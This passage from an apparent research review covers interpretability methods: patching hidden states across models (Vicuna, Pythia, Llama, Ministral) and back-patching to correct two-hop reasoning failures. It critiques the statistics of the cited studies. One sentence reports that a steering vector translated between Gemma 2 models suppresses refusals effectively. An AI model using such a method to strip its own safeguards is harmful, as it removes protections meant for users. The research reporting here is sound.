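Busigin and Pinter's study doesn't establish that names work the same way. As they acknowledge, their method excludes names that always take several tokens, because it needs a single-token version of each word for comparison. In one of their controls, copying the layer 1 attention output closed only 6.2% of the gap for ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", against 50.8% for split words on the same measure. "Will Smith" is two whole words that together pick out one person, so it could behave like either an ordinary phrase or a split word. The closest evidence on names is a study by Feucht and colleagues, cited by Kaplan and colleagues, which found that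 models "forget" the preceding tokens at the end of both multi-word entities and multi-token words, as though they had merged them into one unit.

### Reading a small model with a larger one

A small model's hidden states may contain information that the model can't express well. Ghandeharioun and colleagues therefore tried patching these states into a larger model of the same family, from Vicuna 7B to 13B and from Pythia 6.9B to 12B. The models in each pair have hidden states of different sizes, so learned affine maps translate between them.

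The first cross-model test repeated the next-token experiment. Across a grid of layer pairs, precision@1 peaked at about 0.7 for Vicuna and 0.8 for Pythia. It was highest when the two layers were at corresponding depths, and inserting the state at an early layer of the larger model worked best. Although these figures are for the best layer pairs, they show that a simple map can carry a good deal of information from one model to the other.

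The cross-model results don't show whether the larger model's output reflects the smaller model's prediction or its own. Two models of the same family often predict the same next word. If the map turns a state from the 7B model into roughly what the 13B model would have computed from the same text, the 13B model may just be making its own prediction. Only cases where the two models disagree could distinguish between these explanations.

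Vicuna 13B generally described entities from Vicuna 7B's hidden states better than Vicuna 7B did, for both popular and rare entities. Cross-model patching helped less with Pythia, where the 6.9B model also described its own states better than the 12B model described its own. Ghandeharioun and colleagues speculate that the larger Pythia is geared more towards producing output than processing its input. The evidence that a larger model gives better descriptions thus comes from one pair of models. The advantage may also reflect facts the larger model learned in training, especially for rare entities, about which it probably learned more.

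### Crossing to another family

Ghandeharioun and colleagues left patching between model families to future work, and Li and colleagues appear to have been the first to try it. They trained an affine map from Llama 3.1 8B to Ministral 8B, then repeated the fact-extraction tasks by patching states from Llama's layer 15 into Ministral's first layer.

Ministral's accuracy ranged from 0.00 to 0.14 over the six tasks, but Llama reading itself with the same pair of layers scored only 0.04 to 0.22. On average, accuracy fell from 0.12 with Llama to 0.08 with Ministral, though Ministral did better on currencies and constellations. Because Llama's own accuracy was so low, the test gives little evidence about how much accuracy is lost in translating between model families.

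The result is clearer for their LatentQA readers. A Llama reader scored between 0.41 and 0.84 on Llama's states, while a Ministral reader trained on the same kind of data scored between 0.00 and 0.20, so training on another family's states did not make up for the mismatch.

### A close match that did not help

Even between models of the same family, accurately mapping one model's states to another's doesn't guarantee that the second model can use them. Zhang and Xin (2026) mapped states from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. After normalization for length, the translated states matched the larger model's own with a cosine similarity of about 0.97, where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction.

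Both models read the same context and question, and the experimenters then replaced the larger model's states about two thirds of the way through its layers with states translated from the smaller model. Accuracy on 396 questions fell from 0.088 to 0.003. Part of the problem was that the translated vectors were about 80 times too short, but correcting their length raised accuracy only to 0.008. Giving the larger model its own states through the same procedure did not change its accuracy, so the procedure did not cause the drop. Translated states from the wrong question did about as badly as those from the right one, so the translation seems to have preserved little information specific to the question.

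This task differs from describing a state. The larger model already had the whole question and suitable states of its own, and the replacement overwrote those states along the entire prompt. A Patchscope overwrites only one placeholder, which held nothing useful, and leaves the rest of the target prompt intact. A rough translation might be enough to convey "American actor" but too inaccurate to replace a half-finished chain of reasoning. The models are also tiny, and they answered fewer than one question in ten correctly even before the replacement. One finding still applies to describing states, namely that similarity between them is a poor measure of whether another model can use them.

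Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, had more success with a less demanding kind of transfer. They used an affine map to translate steering vectors, which push a model towards some behaviour when added to its hidden states, from Gemma 2 2B to Gemma 2 9B. A translated vector that suppresses refusals worked about as well as one derived from the 9B model itself. On most of the multiple-choice tasks tested, translated vectors and the 9B model's own vectors shifted the answers in similar ways.

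A steering vector is an average over many prompts and represents one broad tendency. It is added to the receiving model's own states and doesn't replace them. The state for a particular name has to convey much finer detail. Bello and colleagues tested only models that share a tokenizer, and they cite concurrent work by Oozeer and colleagues that found mixed or negative results for affine maps.

### Kinship matters more than size

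Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a larger model gives better descriptions, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe components of Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states, then tested them on whole states, which the models had not seen in training. Another model used each description to predict where in a text Llama's states would align with the described state. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns, multiplied by 100.

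| Reading model | Score on Llama 3.1 8B's states |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained, best of five input scales | 43.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map trained beforehand | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, map starting from random values | 12.6 |

The 70B model did worse than a model about a ninth of its size, and a better map closed only part of the gap. The untrained 8B model also beat the 70B model, although its score is raised by choosing the best of five attempts. This untrained baseline works much like a Patchscope, because it inserts the state into the input layer of a prompt that asks what the state means.

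Li, Guo and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. The second row of the table suggests a looser version of this claim, since Llama 3 8B did just as well despite being a different model. They also found that a reader scores higher when its states are more similar to those of the inspected model. On the kind of component used in training, the 70B model with the better map came close to the 8B model, so its weakness is mainly in generalizing to whole states.

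These results and the Vicuna experiment measure different things, which is why they seem to contradict each other. Overlap with Wikipedia is high when the description of Diana is correct, and a more knowledgeable inspecting model can supply that description once it has recognized the name. The correlation score is high when the description predicts how the inspected model's own states behave, and knowing more about the world helps less with that. Testing names that Vicuna 7B gets wrong and Vicuna 13B gets right would show whether the larger model is describing the smaller model's states or drawing on its own knowledge, because a faithful description should repeat the smaller model's mistake.

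## Can patching correct two-step reasoning errors?

The last experiment in *Patchscopes* uses patching to change a model's answer, whereas the earlier ones use it to help people read a hidden state. A model may correctly state that Microsoft created Visual Basic Script and that Satya Nadella is Microsoft's CEO, yet fail to complete "The current CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script". This is a two-hop question because answering it requires two facts in sequence. Microsoft is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but doesn't appear in the question.

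Ghandeharioun and colleagues divide the question into two parts and join them with a patch.

1. The model processes "the company that created Visual Basic Script". The experimenter keeps the hidden state of the last token at one source layer. If the model has worked out the first hop by then, this state represents Microsoft.
2. The model processes "The current CEO of" as far as the target layer.
3. The experimenter overwrites the state of "of" with the saved state, and the run continues. The model is now completing something like "The current CEO of Microsoft".

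In an ordinary run, the model has to find both the company and its CEO in one pass through the layers. If the state at the end of the question doesn't represent Microsoft until halfway up, only the upper layers are left to find the CEO. The patch inserts the representation of Microsoft at a lower layer, which leaves more layers for that second step.

Most successes came from patching into layers 6 to 16 of Vicuna 13B's 40, and most source layers worked. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that later target layers fail because the model has already processed "CEO of" and can no longer combine it with the company.

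### A test on 46 questions

Combining known facts gave 1,104 two-hop questions, but Vicuna 13B knew both facts for only 46 of them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested these 46.

| Method | Reported accuracy | Count out of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 19.57% | 9 |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 35.71% | No whole number fits |
| Patching | 50% | 23 |

The step-by-step figure is consistent with 15 correct answers out of 42, so four questions may be missing from that run. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

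The scores are imprecise because there are so few questions. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard measure of sampling error, is about 36% to 64% for patching. If step-by-step reasoning got 15 out of 42, its interval is about 23% to 51%, which overlaps widely with patching's. Patching's lead over the question alone is more secure, since the question alone got 9 out of 46, which gives an interval of about 11% to 33%.

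The questions are also similar. In 33 of the 46, the reasoning goes from a food to its country, and then to that country's capital, largest city, language or currency. The same dish could therefore appear in up to four questions. Only seven go from a product to a company's CEO, as in the Visual Basic example.

The comparison favoured patching. Under any-layer scoring, patching had up to 1,600 attempts at each question, while the other methods had one each. The experimenters also marked where each question divides for patching. Step-by-step reasoning was limited to 20 tokens, which is often too few to state an intermediate step and then the answer.

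It is also unclear how many errors patching corrected, because the 46 questions include the nine that Vicuna answered correctly without patching. Patching corrected 14 of the 37 errors if it also succeeded on all nine, and 23 if it failed on all nine.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that they used their knowledge of how the questions were built. They call the experiment a proof of concept and step-by-step (chain-of-thought) reasoning a reference point, not necessarily a rival. They also note that generating steps gives a model more computation, whereas a patch between two known layers needs only a fixed number of runs. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but the data are too weak to support the paper's introduction, which describes patching as "outperforming chain-of-thought".

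### The "too late" hypothesis

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied the same kind of failure on a much larger scale in *Hopping Too Late*. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, in "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono.

A model could name Yoko Ono as the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" without identifying John Lennon, because the song is closely associated with Ono. To filter out such shortcuts, the researchers also tried "The spouse of the performer is" and "The spouse of Imagine is", and dropped the question if either one produced Ono. They did this separately for six models, which left over 70,000 questions for each. From these they sampled questions that the model answered correctly and questions that it got wrong despite answering each hop correctly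 on its own. The second group had 202 to 595 questions per model.

They then patched the state of the last token of "Imagine" into the entity-description prompt. The patched model named the bridge entity in 41% to 78% of cases, depending on the model and on whether it had answered the question correctly. These scores are generous because a case counts if the entity is named at any layer, with three samples for each pair of layers. On average, the bridge entity first appeared between 14% and 37% of the way up the network. The final answer first appeared at the prompt's last token, between 38% and 55% of the way up.

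This order led Biran and colleagues to the "too late" hypothesis. The early layers must hold factual knowledge, because the model uses them for the first hop. If the model resolves the bridge entity too late, it has to do the second hop in upper layers, which may not hold the necessary fact.

To test this, the researchers reran each failed question and copied the state of one token from a later layer back to an earlier layer at the same position. This "back-patching" lets the early layers work on a state that the model has already processed. They tried it on the last token of the first hop ("Imagine") and on the last token of the prompt ("is"). The table gives the average layer at which the bridge entity first appeared and the share of failed questions that back-patching could correct.

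| Model (layers) | Bridge entity, correct answers | Bridge entity, failed answers | Corrected at "Imagine" | Corrected at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

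The layer averages only partly support the hypothesis. The bridge entity appeared at least one layer later in failed answers for three of the models, and the difference was negligible for LLaMA 2 7B. In LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in failed answers. Pythia 6.9B also had the highest correction rate, which is odd if back-patching works by compensating for the bridge entity appearing late. However, the averages exclude questions where the bridge entity never appeared, so they could miss some late cases.

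The correction rates also depend on knowing the answer. A 40-layer model has 780 ways to copy a state from a later layer to an earlier one, and Biran and colleagues counted a question as corrected if any of them gave the right answer. Someone who didn't know the answer would get hundreds of outputs with no way to tell which to trust. Back-patching also scored 100% on questions the models had already answered correctly, but under the same rule, so this doesn't mean that a typical back-patch leaves a correct answer intact. Biran and colleagues say the method is not practical for answering questions and that step-by-step prompting would be far more effective.

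### Do the successes depend on what the patch contains?

Neither Ghandeharioun and colleagues nor Biran and colleagues report a control with unrelated vectors, such as states taken from a different question. Some of their successes could therefore come from disturbing the model in hundreds of ways until it happens to produce the right name.

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, ran such a control on 1,319 arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark. They had the model solve each problem step by step and saved the hidden states of the tokens it wrote. They then gave the model the same problem with an instruction to state only the answer, and patched one saved state into the last position of this prompt, at the layer it came from. They tried every token of the written reasoning at about half of the layers.

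Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems when answering directly and 84.6% when reasoning step by step. With patching, at least one attempt succeeded on 99.5% of the problems, including most of those the model got wrong with step-by-step reasoning.

For the control, Mehrafarin and colleagues took about 65,000 successful patches from 100 problems and replaced each state with a random vector of the same length. The model still gave the right answer 20.7% of the time, so about four fifths of the successes depended on the content of the state. There were about 650 successful patches per problem, so random vectors might also score well when one success per problem is enough, unless their successes were concentrated in a few problems.

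Most of the successful states probably did not contain the answer. States from the first quarter of the written reasoning worked 33.6% of the time, against 22.0% for the last quarter, where the answer is nearly or fully worked out. States of verbs worked more than twice as often as states of calculated results. After the patch, the model was also right far more often when it wrote out full reasoning (62.5%) than when it gave only a short answer (10.8%).

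Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that early states encode information that is useful for solving the problem. These states may instead mostly trigger the model to start reasoning despite the instruction, since the prompt still contains the whole problem. This could explain part of the success of back-patching, where the prompt also contains the full question, but it can't explain the Visual Basic result, where the second prompt contains only "The current CEO of" and the company has to come from the patch.

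### Other explanations for failed hops

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, found a different fault in the upper layers. They studied prompts such as "Wolfgang Amadeus Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge entity is his mother, Maria, and the answer is his father, Leopold. Llama 2 7B chose the right person on 52.3% of 568 questions about people and the bridge entity on 42.4%.

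In the failed cases, information about the mother reached the end of the prompt around layer 28, near the top of the network. The remaining layers made the answer, "Leopold", more likely, but they made the bridge entity, "Maria", even more likely. The upper layers therefore contained some of the knowledge needed for the second hop. Yu and colleagues describe this result as partial agreement with the "too late" hypothesis. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) summarizes both studies as evidence that models often find the bridge entity but don't use it in the higher layers.

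*Layer-Order Inversion* casts doubt on whether models always take the hops in order. It finds no reversal in the order for two-hop questions. For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, however, a Patchscope could on average read the final answer at the end of the prompt by layer 4.2, but could not read the first bridge entity at the subject until layer 5.6. The paper proposes that models recall likely answers early, from the context as a whole, and select among them later. On this view, back-patching works by strengthening weak early recall, and the model may not have been carrying out the hops one by one.

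Back-patching also gives a model more layers of computation, which might improve accuracy regardless of what the patched state contains. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) provides some evidence against this from models that process both images and text. It identified the best layers to patch for each model and task, then repeated the back-patch up to ten times. In all but one combination of model and task, accuracy fell with repeats after the first application. The paper suggests that repeated patching makes the states less and less like those the layers learned to handle. Extra computation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gains.

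### Choosing the patch in advance

A patching method is useful for answering questions only if it can choose the patch without knowing the answer. In *Auto-Patching*, Jan, Tahory and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to decide which tokens to back-patch in LLaMA 2 7B, always from layer 15 to layer 8. Accuracy on 1,024 two-hop questions rose from 18.45% to 23.63%, compared with 27.44% for step-by-step prompting. The classifier chose almost every token except a few such as full stops and the start-of-text marker, so the result is better evidence for back-patching nearly everything between two fixed layers than for learned selection. The gain of about 53 questions is far below the roughly 41% that Biran and colleagues got from the same model by searching all the layer pairs, though they used different questions.

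Yu and colleagues got better results by training a small attention module. After an ordinary run, the module lets the states at layer 6 take in information from all positions in the layers above, and the model then runs again. On two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset, Llama 3 8B's accuracy rose from 11.5% to 47.8%, and three other models gained about 30 points or more. In the Mozart example, the module mainly copied information from "mother" at layers 27 to 30 into the last token at layer 6. It had learned where to find the useful state and where to put it, which Biran and colleagues' search could determine only in hindsight. However, each model was compared with and without the trained module, so training on the task may account for some of the gain.

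Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, extended the arithmetic work to 25 tasks and trained probes to predict which saved states would give the right answer when patched. Given one successful and one unsuccessful state, the probes ranked the successful one higher 84% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 80% for Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 50% for guessing.

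They then built a direction for each question $q$:

$$d_q \propto c_q^+ - 0.5\,c_q^-,$$

where $c_q^+$ is the average of the states that worked and $c_q^-$ the average of those that failed. Turning the last state of the direct-answer prompt to point in this direction raised Llama's mean accuracy from 46% to 85%. Step-by-step reasoning reached 69% and used about ten times as many tokens.

That comparison is unequal because sorting the states into successes and failures requires knowing the correct answer. On a true-or-false question, the successful states are those that make the model say the right word, so the direction may contain little more than the answer. This is less likely on GSM8K, where the model still wrote out short calculations.

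Mehrafarin and Konstas found no way to get the direction without the answer. Averaging the directions across a task left Llama's accuracy at 46%, and training a model to predict the direction from the prompt didn't improve it either. The probes can be used on a new question without its answer, but they require the hidden states from the model's step-by-step solution, and by the time the model has written that, it has usually reached an answer already.
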